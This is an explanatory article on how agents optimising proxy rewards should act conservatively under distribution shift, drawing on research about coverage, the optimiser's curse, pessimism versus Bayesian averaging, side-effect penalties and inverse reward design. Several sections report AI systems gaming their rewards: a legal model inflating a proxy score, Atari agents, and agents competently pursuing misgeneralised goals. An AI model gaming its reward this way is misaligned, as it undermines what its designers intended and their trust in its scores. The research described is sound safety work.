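# Conservative action under distribution shift in agents that optimise proxy rewards

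## Proxy rewards, training coverage and distribution shift

Conservative action under distribution shift is the AI safety problem of how an artificial agent should behave in situations unlike those in which its designers fitted and tested its goal. Designers usually express this goal as a number to maximise, which is a proxy for what they want. The proxy matches what they want reasonably well in the situations they had in mind, but they can only guess how well it matches in others.

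*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five research problems behind accidents in machine learning. It classes reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers meant, as a problem of having the wrong objective function, and distributional shift as a problem of undesirable behaviour during learning. An agent that pursues an imperfect objective in unfamiliar situations has both problems.

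### An agent and its reward

Take a household robot that clears tables. Its *state* is everything about the situation that bears on its next choice: where each object lies, where its arm is, who is in the room. An *action* is something it can do next, such as gripping a mug. Its *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ attaches a number to taking that action in that state, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected discounted total

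$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a mug put away three steps from now counts for 0.73 of a mug put away at once. The vocabulary carries over to language models: Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the prompt as the state and the response as the action.

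The *true reward* $R^*$ scores outcomes as the robot's designers would want. Nobody can write it down in full, so the designers supply a *proxy reward* $\hat R$. Suppose they write a rule by hand that gives the robot one point for every loose object it moves from the table to the cupboard. In the homes where they tested it, the loose objects were mugs and plates, and the rule worked. Then a family leaves a half-finished jigsaw on the table with 300 loose pieces around it. The robot would earn 300 points for putting the pieces in the cupboard, more than for weeks of clearing away dishes, and the family would be furious. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the reward gap as $\Delta(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) - R^*(s,a)$. The gap is close to zero for moving the mugs and very large for moving the jigsaw pieces.

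The other way to get a proxy is to learn it. The designers show people two recordings of the robot at work, ask which is better, and fit a *reward model* to the answers. The usual fit, which Liu and colleagues trace to Bradley and Terry's 1952 model of paired comparisons, makes the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ in situation $x$ depend only on the difference in their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

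Scores of 3 and 1 for two recordings predict that people will choose the first 88% of the time, and so do scores of 13 and 11. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, described the appeal of reward modelling as separating what to achieve, which people teach through feedback, from how to achieve it, which the agent works out. For language models, feedback now comes from a wider range of sources. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists human annotations, labels from other AI systems and programmatic verifiers (programs that check an answer).

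A learned proxy saves the designers from having to define "tidy", but if no recording showed a jigsaw, the proxy's score for a room with one in it is whatever the fitted function happens to extrapolate. Leike and colleagues point out that machine-learning models typically predict well only on inputs like their training data, yet a reward model has to be accurate about states the agent has never visited. Otherwise it can't guide the agent towards the good ones or away from the bad ones.

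### Coverage

*Coverage* is how densely the data used to fit and test the proxy represent a given state or action. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a number on it. Let $D_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of cases behind the reward model and $D_\theta$ the distribution that the deployed policy produces. Their coverage coefficient is

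$$C(\theta) = \sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\theta \,\|\, D_{\text{train}})} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\theta}{D_{\text{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]},$$

and they prove that the average gap between proxy and true reward in deployment is at most $C(\theta)$ times the proxy's root-mean-square error on its training distribution.

In the robot example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, 1 in 100 training tables held a puzzle or a board game, half the tables in the new home do, and the robot behaves the same way as before at each kind of table. Then $C = \sqrt{0.5^2/0.99 + 0.5^2/0.01} \approx 5$, so a proxy with a root-mean-square error of 0.05 in training could be off by as much as 0.25 on average. If no training table held a puzzle or a board game, the second denominator is zero, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no limit, though the proxy may still be right. The upper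 bound also depends on the training error measured against the true reward, which designers usually can't observe from comparisons either.

A large dataset can still have poor coverage. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) treats coverage as a property of the features a model uses to describe each case. If the pool of recorded cases leaves out a feature that the best policy relies on, no method of choosing which cases to label can recover it.

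### How deployment leaves coverage

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent encounters in training and those it encounters in deployment. It arises in at least three ways.

Distribution shift can occur because the world changes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash predictor trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, a change the predictor did not cause. For robots, the causes are often ordinary. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) mentions interfering people, materials that the robot's appendages cannot handle, and mechanical wear.

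**An agent's own optimisation can cause distribution shift.** Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for cases where an algorithm's behaviour changes the distribution of its own inputs. Something similar happens when a policy trains against a fixed proxy. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward scored surface features of its text. Over roughly 15,000 reward calls, the smoothed proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed flat near zero. The law and the questions were unchanged, but the policy had moved towards the kind of text that the proxy overrated. Tang and colleagues' coefficient separates this cause from outside change because it is bounded by the product of two factors, one for new prompts and one for new responses. If those factors are 2 and 5, the permitted error grows up to tenfold.

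**Features that always occurred together in training may not do so in deployment.** *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training its partner was an expert bot that always took the right order, so following the partner also meant visiting the spheres correctly. The researchers then swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it past many obstacles and kept collecting negative rewards, even though those rewards were part of what it observed. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in deployment competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. Only the pairing of a partner with a wrong order was new, since the spheres, the terrain and the presence of a partner were all familiar.

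The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) also distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from auto-induced shift, because goal misgeneralisation takes the training and test distributions as given, whereas in auto-induced shift the system itself alters the data. The two can occur together, as in another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, a small grid game. The agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters on contact. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed instead of apples. By destroying the monsters, the agent had itself created conditions in which collecting shields no longer helped its score. An agent trained on 100-step episodes encountered monster-free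 boards during training and did not have this problem.

### Missing data and chance

The table-clearing robot cannot be sure whether a mug nudged near the edge will fall or whether the family wants to keep the jigsaw. Whether the mug falls is partly a matter of chance, which statisticians call *aleatoric* uncertainty. The robot's uncertainty about the jigsaw is *epistemic*, because it lacks data about what the family wants. The textbook test for distinguishing the two is whether more data would remove the uncertainty.

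That test needs a qualification, which Young (2026) supplies with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Every training case comes from region 0, where the label is a fair coin flip. In region 1, the label equals a hidden bit that has no influence on region 0. No number of training cases will move the prediction for region 1 from fifty-fifty, but a single observation from region 1 settles it. There are therefore three kinds of uncertainty to distinguish: chance, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. The uncertainty about the jigsaw is of the third kind, because another thousand recordings of dirty plates would not reduce it, but one question to the family would.

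Young also works out what happens when the region is rare in training rather than absent. If it makes up a share $\eta$ of the cases, a data set much smaller than $1/\eta$ is nearly useless for learning about it. For example, if one home in 10,000 has puzzles, data from 1,000 homes will probably include no home with puzzles.

Some researchers would drop the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" altogether. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that they have acquired too many meanings, and proposes deriving a measure of uncertainty from the decision at hand and its associated loss. The criticism is fair, but the distinction is still useful for an agent with a doubtful proxy, as long as one also asks where the additional data would come from.

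### Proxy error, skill error and errors about the world

A robot rewarded for putting mugs away can fail in different ways. If a wet mug slips from its grip, it has made an error of skill. If it puts the mug on a shelf that it predicted would hold, and the shelf tips, its model of the world was wrong. If it puts the mug away perfectly and receives its reward, but the owner was still drinking from it, the failure is a *proxy error*. The quickest way to tell these errors apart is to compare the reward the robot predicted, the reward it received and the owner's verdict. When the robot receives the reward but the owner is unhappy with the result, the fault lies in the proxy. When the robot predicted a reward and received none, the fault lies in its skill or its world model.

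One side of this division is what Leike and colleagues call the *reward-result gap*, the difference between the reward model and the reward function that the agent's behaviour appears to optimise. The gap can appear even when the reward is good, for instance because rewards are too sparse, training stalls or the agent explores too little.

Goal misgeneralisation does not fit neatly under proxy rewards, because it can occur when the reward is correct. The agent among the coloured spheres had a correct reward throughout training and kept its skills, but its policy had come to follow the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues contrast this with a capability failure, which they produced by turning the same agent's view upside down. It then got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. An error about the goal does more harm when the agent is competent. Idle or random behaviour would usually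 have earned a reward of 0 or 1, whereas following the wrong partner earned a heavily negative total.

The remedies also differ. Practice with wet mugs can improve the robot's grip, but the robot needs feedback on what the owner values to learn about half-finished drinks. Leike and colleagues considered distribution shift more serious for the reward model than for the policy, because engineers can sometimes repair a policy with further training if the reward model is intact.

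### What makes an action conservative

An action is *conservative* relative to some baseline. Let $V_r(s,a)$ be the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ if $r$ were the true reward. One way to write the idea is that $a$ is conservative relative to a baseline action $b$, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

$$V_r(s,a) \ge V_r(s,b) - \varepsilon$$

for every reward function $r$ that the evidence still leaves plausible. Say that leaving the jigsaw alone scores 0 either way, that clearing it scores +1 if the pieces are rubbish, and −20 if the family wants them. With leaving it alone as the baseline and a tolerance of 2, clearing fails the test, however likely it is that the pieces are rubbish.

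*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses *conservative agency* in a related sense, to mean optimising the main reward while preserving the ability to optimise others. Leaving the jigsaw in place also preserves that ability, since the robot can still clear it tomorrow.

How well a penalty for side effects works depends on the baseline it uses, and the obvious baselines have faults. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalised an agent for departing from a baseline state and compared several baselines in toy environments. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it, because the penalty counted eating as an irreversible change. When the baseline was the state the world would have reached had the agent never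 acted, the agent earned its reward for lifting a vase off a belt and then put it back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without the agent. They preferred to compare the consequences of each action, including later ones, with those of doing nothing at that step alone. This removed both faults in their tests, though they do not claim that it removes all faults.

Doing nothing is safe only in some places. A vacuum cleaner that stops in the hall is at worst a minor obstacle. Regulations for automated cars require a comparable fallback, a manoeuvre towards a *minimal risk condition*, which normally means coming to a halt. But Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that this condition is only the least risky one available and need not be safe. Stopping in a motorway traffic lane is usually not considered safe, while the hard shoulder usually carries the least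 risk. According to *When Stopping Fails* (2026), treating a stop as safe assumes that less motion means less risk and that the surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Both assumptions hold in the hall, but on a motorway a baseline of "stop where you are" would let an action pass the test above and still be terrible. Designers therefore have to choose the baseline for the state the agent is in.

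The table-clearing robot's designers first infer what the training homes left undecided, such as whether the robot was meant to clear loose objects or dirty ones. They then use the remaining interpretations to estimate how reliable the proxy's score is in each state, and have the robot optimise with that estimate instead of the raw score. Once it is in a family's home, the robot has to detect that a table is unfamiliar and then act. It might ask about the jigsaw and put away the mugs in the meantime.

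## Why reliance on the proxy should fall where coverage is weak

There are three arguments for relying less on a proxy where coverage is weak: training data don't determine the reward in situations they don't cover, choosing the highest-scoring action favours actions whose scores are too high, and some mistakes are permanent. None of these arguments establishes how cautious an agent should be, and researchers disagree about whether it needs any caution beyond calculating expected values correctly.

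### Many rewards fit the same data

Suppose a robot learns to make coffee on a counter that holds only mugs and ingredients. After deployment, it finds a vase between its arm and the coffee machine. Breaking the vase could be bad, neutral or even good, if the owner wants to get rid of it. All three possibilities fit everything the robot saw in training, so fitting the proxy more carefully to the same data would not help. Lavaland, a small test world described in the next section, has the same ambiguity by design.

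Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a general version by counting. If a function assigns one of $k$ values to each of $n$ inputs, and a learner has seen the values of $m$ inputs, then $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data perfectly. For any unseen input, equal numbers of these functions assign each of the $k$ values. In the robot's case, suppose the inputs are ten kinds of object and the values are whether breaking that kind is good, neutral or bad. After feedback on eight kinds, none of them vases, $3^2 = 9$ reward functions remain, and three of them make breaking the vase good. A learner that began by treating all functions as equally likely would still give each answer a probability of one third.

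Taken alone, the count would also be a reason for the robot to stop at a mug two centimetres to the left of any mug in training, which nobody thinks it should do. Learners generalise because they favour some functions over others before they see any data. In one of Ebtekar and colleagues' examples, a function on the numbers 0 to 18 gives 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11. Most people would guess that it gives 0 at 0, although a cubic (in arithmetic modulo 19) fits the three points equally well and gives 9. The preference for the straight line has to come from outside the data. Past success can't justify it without assuming some other preference, because working out which preferences succeed is itself a learning problem to which the same count applies.

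Underdetermination therefore justifies caution only when the rewards that still fit the data disagree and are all plausible. A reward that changes sign when a mug moves two centimetres is too contrived to count. "Make coffee and ignore everything else" and "make coffee without breaking things" are both plausible because they are simple, and the robot's training cannot distinguish them. Weak coverage usually leaves more disagreements like this, but the training data can lack a red mug without leaving any real doubt about the reward.

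### The highest score is usually too high

Suppose now that the proxy's errors average zero for every option. The option with the highest score will still tend to have a positive error, because a positive error helped put it on top. Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*, a name from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ its score. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest score and $i'$ the option that is truly best. Then

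$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

The first step holds because $i'$ is at least as good as $i^*$, and the second because no option scores higher than $i^*$. The errors average zero, so the right-hand side does too, and the average overrating on the left is therefore at least zero.

The size of the effect depends on the number of options. If $n$ options are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's average overrating is

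$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n F(x)^{n-1} f(x)\, dx,$$

where $f$ and $F$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. This comes to $0.85\sigma$ for three options, $1.54\sigma$ for ten and about $2.5\sigma$ for 100. A robot that scores 100 equally good ways of clearing a table, with an error standard deviation of 2 points, should expect its favourite to be worth 5 points less than its score.

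Overrating is worst when the options are equally good, because when they differ, the best one sometimes ranks first on its true value rather than through error. It shrinks as the options grow further apart, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) finds that when three options lie one error standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and still overrates the choice by 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. Errors that all the options share do less damage. If a proxy overrates everything in an unfamiliar kitchen by 3 points, the ranking doesn't change.

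An agent can overrate an option and still be right to choose it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, makes this point about decision trees, where a decision-maker can choose sensibly at every branch and still expect too much from the result. If every score is equally noisy and the options are otherwise alike, the option with the highest score remains the best bet.

When coverage is uneven, maximising the proxy leads an agent to favour the actions that the proxy scores least accurately. For example, an agent might choose among 100 familiar actions and 100 unfamiliar ones, with true rewards that all follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the proxy's error variance is 0.1 for the familiar actions and 4 for the unfamiliar ones, the scores have standard deviations of $\sqrt{1.1}$ and $\sqrt{5}$. On average, the best-scoring familiar action will have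 a score of about 2.6 and a true reward of 2.4, while the best-scoring unfamiliar action will have a score of about 5.6 and a true reward of only 1.1. An agent that takes the highest score will therefore nearly always choose an unfamiliar action and get less than half the reward that the best-scoring familiar action would have given it.

### Early results with learned reward models

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues reported reward hacking among Atari-playing agents that learned from reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect for language models in 2022, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a proxy on the gold model's judgements, optimised a policy against the proxy, and tracked the gold score. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the finding, the gold score first rose with the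 square root of the policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from its starting point, then declined. KL divergence measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the old one's. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports a similar decline for direct preference optimisation, which tunes a policy on comparisons without training a separate reward model.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the set-up in September 2026 to find out how much more optimisation extra data allows. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They sampled up to 8,192 responses to a prompt and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. For each proxy, they recorded the largest average gain in gold score at any number of samples. As the training data grew from 600 comparisons to 300,000, this peak gain for the smallest proxy grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where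 $M$ is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 99% of the variation, against 57% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Because these results concern the peak, they support Gao and colleagues' account of the rise more directly than their account of the fall.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the true gain $\Delta$ that any policy can get from the comparisons:

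$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true rewards, $K$ is the divergence from the starting policy, and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt, so a small $p$ means weak coverage. With 300,000 comparisons and no limit on $K$, the bound is $5.2\sigma$ if every response is relevant to every prompt, but just below $1\sigma$ if only one in a million is relevant to a given prompt. Because $K$ is already unlimited, more optimisation cannot make up the difference. The proof treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise between similar responses, so these numbers are an illustration rather than a forecast.

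### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The third argument is that a wrong guess can lose much more than a right one gains. Suppose that reaching straight through the vase earns the coffee robot 1 point more than going round it if the owner doesn't care about the vase, and 20 points less if the owner does. Reaching through is worthwhile only if the robot is more than 20/21, or about 95%, sure that the owner doesn't care, so a proxy that is right about nine objects in ten is not reliable enough. If the robot could restore the vase perfectly, so that a mistake lost it only 1 point, it would need to be just over 50% sure.

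Permanent mistakes also undermine trial and error. Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees in effect try every option and rely on being able to recover from the bad ones. The theorems about asking and abstaining, which concern the choice of action after an alarm, don't assume that recovery is possible. If each of 100 unfamiliar actions has a 1% chance of causing a permanent disaster, an agent that tries them all has a 37% chance of avoiding one.

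Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, take this concern furthest. They model an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy over outcomes, and prove conditions under which it tends to do much worse than a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. In one of their examples, a humanoid robot whose joints are controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that instead maximises a reward produced by an untrained network may make the world unrecognisable. Under their conditions, a safe proxy would need a prohibitive amount of information about the true reward.

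The result assumes that the vast majority of possible outcomes are far worse than the present, which people can reasonably dispute. It also assumes that the agent treats its proxy as the true reward. An agent that had a correct prior and averaged over all the rewards consistent with its evidence would do at least as well on average as the ignorant policy, because it could choose that policy. Leike and colleagues noted in 2018 that a more capable agent is also better at avoiding unsafe states. Inaction can also do permanent harm, as when a car stops in a motorway lane.

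### Averaging or pessimism

Whether a correct average is enough is easiest to see with two options. Suppose that before the agent sees any scores, it expects the true reward of each option to have mean 0 and variance 1. Each score equals the true reward plus an independent normal error with variance $s^2$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\text{posterior mean} = \frac{\text{score}}{1+s^2}, \qquad \text{posterior variance} = \frac{s^2}{1+s^2}.$$

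The formula shrinks noisier scores further towards the prior mean of 0. Option A comes from a well-covered part of the training data and option B from a poorly covered part.

| Option | Score | Error variance | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| B | 3.0 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.89 | −0.29 |
| B, with a higher score | 5.0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

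When B scores 3, an agent that maximises expected value still chooses A, even though B has the higher raw score. It does this without any added caution, because the expected value already discounts B's score for its noise. When B scores 5, the expected-value agent switches to B, while an agent that subtracts one standard deviation stays with A, and the dispute is about which of them is right. Under these assumptions, the expected-value agent prefers B once B's score passes about 4.5, which would happen about once in 50 draws. The agent that subtracts a standard deviation waits until B scores about 7.5, which would happen about once in 2,500.

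In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Smith and Winkler propose correcting for the curse by ranking options by their posterior means. This works because a posterior mean is right on average over all the options that would have received the same score, which is what matters to an agent that chooses by score, whereas an unbiased raw score is right on average over repeated scorings of the same option. Aouad and colleagues show that in their model, when the proxy is the posterior mean, its expected value equals the expected true reward for every policy that uses the same data, however hard that policy optimises. An option with no data gets the prior mean. On this view, extra pessimism lowers expected reward. For example, an agent that refuses B at a score of 5 gives up 0.09 points on average.

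*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) supports the averaging side with an experiment on a two-armed bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payout rates. The training data contained only pulls of one lever, which paid out half the time. The researchers fitted an ensemble of separately trained models and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The disagreement was about ten times greater for the unseen lever. With a large enough penalty on disagreement, the agent pulled the familiar lever every time. Without the penalty, it briefly tried the unseen lever and then stayed with whichever was better.

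Over 100 pulls, the unpenalised agent earned slightly less than the pessimistic one when the unseen lever was worse, and clearly more when it was better. An agent loses 3 points by trying the unseen lever ten times if it pays out 20% of the time, but gains up to 30 by switching to it if it pays out 80% of the time. Ni and colleagues also prove that Bayes-optimal policies beat worst-case ones by a definite margin on data as skewed as this. Their full algorithm matched leading conservative methods overall on 33 benchmark datasets and set new records on seven. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor.

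That algorithm still accounts for coverage. It plans by simulating long sequences of actions, and it stops a simulation when the ensemble's disagreement becomes too large. Versions that simulated only short sequences failed because they badly overestimated the value of their actions. Without the penalty, the researchers therefore had to control this problem in other ways.

### When the prior is wrong

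The usual objection to averaging is that nobody has the correct prior. Ben-Haim sets out the Bayesian remedy and then asks of the probability distributions it needs, "where do you get these pdf's?" Ebtekar and colleagues' counting argument makes this question harder to answer, since the data alone cannot supply those distributions.

A wrong distribution can easily reverse the choice. Suppose the agent believes that B's error variance is 1 when it is really 4. At a score of 5, it calculates a posterior mean of 2.5 instead of 1.0 and confidently chooses B. Pessimism gives little protection here, because the agent's standard deviation for B is also too small, at 0.71. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 1.79, still far above A's 0.61, and the agent would have to subtract almost four before it preferred A. A penalty helps when the uncertainty estimate is moderately wrong, but it can't make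 up for an estimate that is badly wrong where coverage is weak. The formal guarantees for pessimism depend on a similar condition, that the uncertainty estimate is accurate enough.

Ben-Haim proposes a way to choose without any prior. The agent sets a minimum acceptable reward $c$ and picks the option whose score could be furthest wrong before the reward fell below $c$. Taking the error standard deviation $s$ as the unit, that margin is

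$$h = \frac{\text{score} - c}{s}.$$

When B's score is 5 and $c = 0$, A can withstand an error of 3.2 standard deviations and B only 2.5, so the agent picks A. Raising the minimum it demands, $c$, to 0.5 changes the margins to 1.6 and 2.25, so it picks B. A higher requirement can therefore move the agent from the option it understands better to the more uncertain one. The method still needs a sound value for $s$.

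The other common reply is that some harm is irreversible, but an expected-value agent can allow for this if its calculation includes the harm. At a score of 5, B has about a 1.3% chance of a true reward below −1. If such a result also destroyed something worth 10 points, B's expected value would drop to 0.87 and the agent would choose A without any extra pessimism. The agent can choose badly when its calculation leaves the harm out. In a modified version of the bandit, the unseen lever either pays out 80% of the time or ends the game on the first pull. Trying it now gains 30 points or loses 50, so the agent should try it only if it is at least 62.5% sure that the lever is safe.

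A Bayesian agent could make that calculation if some of its models included levers that end games. There is no particular reason to expect such a model in an ensemble trained on data in which no pull ever ended a game. Ni and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent already knows which states end an episode. Both replies therefore rest on the same objection, that the agent's distribution may omit the case that matters most. If it omits nothing important, subtracting a standard deviation only loses reward. Practical agents have a few neural networks instead of a full posterior, so some extra pessimism seems justified where an omitted possibility could cause permanent harm. Where the agent can try something, observe a poor result and go back, the bandit experiment is a good reason to let it try.

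### Alternatives to caution

Designers can reduce the need for caution, and any reward lost to it, by training the agent on more situations. This helped Shah and colleagues' shield-collecting agent once its training included boards without monsters. But designers cannot train an agent on every situation it will meet, because they have to think of each one first, and some do not exist yet when training ends. Adding vases to the coffee robot's training prepares it for vases but not for the next unfamiliar object. Rare situations also require very large data sets, as Young's calculation showed.

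Agents have generalised correctly more often than the counting argument might suggest. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss preliminary evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate an ideal learner that favours short programs, which would help explain why they cope with so many new situations. A robot with a broadly trained model probably has good evidence that people dislike having their vases broken. Designers should use that knowledge because it rules out many otherwise plausible rewards, but it cannot settle whether a particular owner wants to keep a particular vase.

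A person constantly watching the robot could supply the missing fact by telling it to leave the vase alone. But a robot that chooses ten movements a second would need 36,000 judgements an hour, and many would arrive too late. Leike and colleagues considered feedback on every interaction impractical even in training, because an agent may need weeks of play to learn a single Atari game. A second AI system could respond faster, but if it learned from similar data, it would have no better evidence about the vase.

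Designers can reduce the burden by having the robot ask only when it is in doubt. If the same robot asks about one movement in 10,000, it needs three or four answers an hour. It has to recognise which movements are doubtful, and a natural starting point is the set of rewards that its training has not ruled out.

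## Inferring what the training situations left undecided

Designers usually try out a reward function in a few situations and stop editing it once the agent behaves well in them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method based on this observation. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about the true reward, infers which true rewards could have led a designer to write it, and takes all of them into account when planning.

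In the running example, a designer called Alice builds a robot that travels over dirt and grass to a target. She never thinks of lava, so her training map has none and her reward leaves it out. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive straight through any lava it meets.

### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that is good by the true reward. To put this in symbols, let $\phi(\xi)$ count the cells of each terrain that a route $\xi$ crosses. The reward for a route is a weighted sum of these counts, $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, with one weight per terrain. Write $\hat w$ for the weights in Alice's proxy, $w^*$ for the true weights and $M$ for the training map. Let $\phi_{w'}$ be the average counts on the routes that a robot with reward $w'$ takes through $M$. The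 likelihood of Alice's proxy is then

$$P(\hat w \mid w^*, M) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{*\top}\phi_{\hat w})}{Z(w^*)}, \qquad Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_{w'})\, dw',$$

where the integral runs over every proxy $w'$ that she might have written, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks a good one. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over true rewards:

$$P(w^*=w \mid \hat w, M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_{\hat w})}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

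Unlike most normalising constants, $Z(w)$ affects the inference, because it depends on the true reward weights $w$. Suppose the training map offers a short cut over 4 grass cells and a path of 8 dirt cells, and Alice can write only two proxies, one that produces each route. Each dirt cell has a reward of −1, and the robot thinks it equally likely that a grass cell has a reward of −1 or −3. Alice's proxy sends the robot along the path, which is worth −8 either way, so the numerator is the same in both cases. If grass is −1, the short cut would have been worth −4, and with $\beta=1$ Alice would have written this proxy with probability $e^{-8}/(e^{-8}+e^{-4})$, or about 2%. If grass is −3, the short cut would have been worth −12, and the probability is 98%. The robot is therefore now 98% sure that grass is −3, though with $\beta=0.1$ it would be only 60% sure.

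Neither route crosses lava, so the weight on lava multiplies zero in every term and drops out. Unless the prior links lava to grass, the inference leaves the robot's uncertainty about that weight unchanged.

The constant is also what makes the posterior hard to compute. It has to be worked out afresh for every candidate $w$, and each proxy inside the integral requires the solution of a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a finite sample of proxies $w_i$ and replaces the integral with a sum:

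$$Z(w) \approx \exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_w) + \sum_{i} \exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_{w_i}).$$

They found that it helped to include the candidate $w$ itself, which gives the first term. (Their printed equation leaves the exponential off that term, apparently by mistake.) The other approximation integrates over routes instead of proxies:

$$Z(w) \approx \Big(\int \exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))\, d\xi\Big)^{\beta}.$$

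This constant comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations. In effect, the robot computes how it would behave in training under Alice's proxy, then treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it $\beta$ times.

### Planning with the rewards that remain

The robot now has to cross a map with lava. The direct route crosses 4 dirt cells and 2 lava cells, and a detour crosses 10 dirt cells. Suppose three rewards for a lava cell, −5, −1 and 0, fit the training equally well and started out equally likely.

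| Reward per lava cell | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −14 | −10 |
| −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| Average | −8 | −10 |
| Worst case | −14 | −10 |

A planner that maximises the average reward crosses the lava, while one that maximises the worst-case reward goes round it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the worst case because averaging over reward functions amounts to planning with a single average function. In that function a lava cell has a reward of −2, so the spread between −5 and 0 that the inference preserved has no effect on the route.

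As in the dispute over pessimism, the averaging planner is not wrong in principle. If the prior had contained −20 instead of −5, the direct route would have averaged −18 and both planners would have avoided it.

### Lavaland

The experiment used small grid maps that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call Lavaland. Apart from the targets, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the share of test runs in which the robot touched lava.

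In two easy versions, the robot had ready-made terrain indicators. One version introduced lava, as in the worked example. In the other, two sensors always agreed in training, but on the new cells one reported grass and the other a target. A robot that took its proxy literally could head for these cells. The inference showed that training had not established which sensor mattered, so the cautious robot went to a target on which both agreed.

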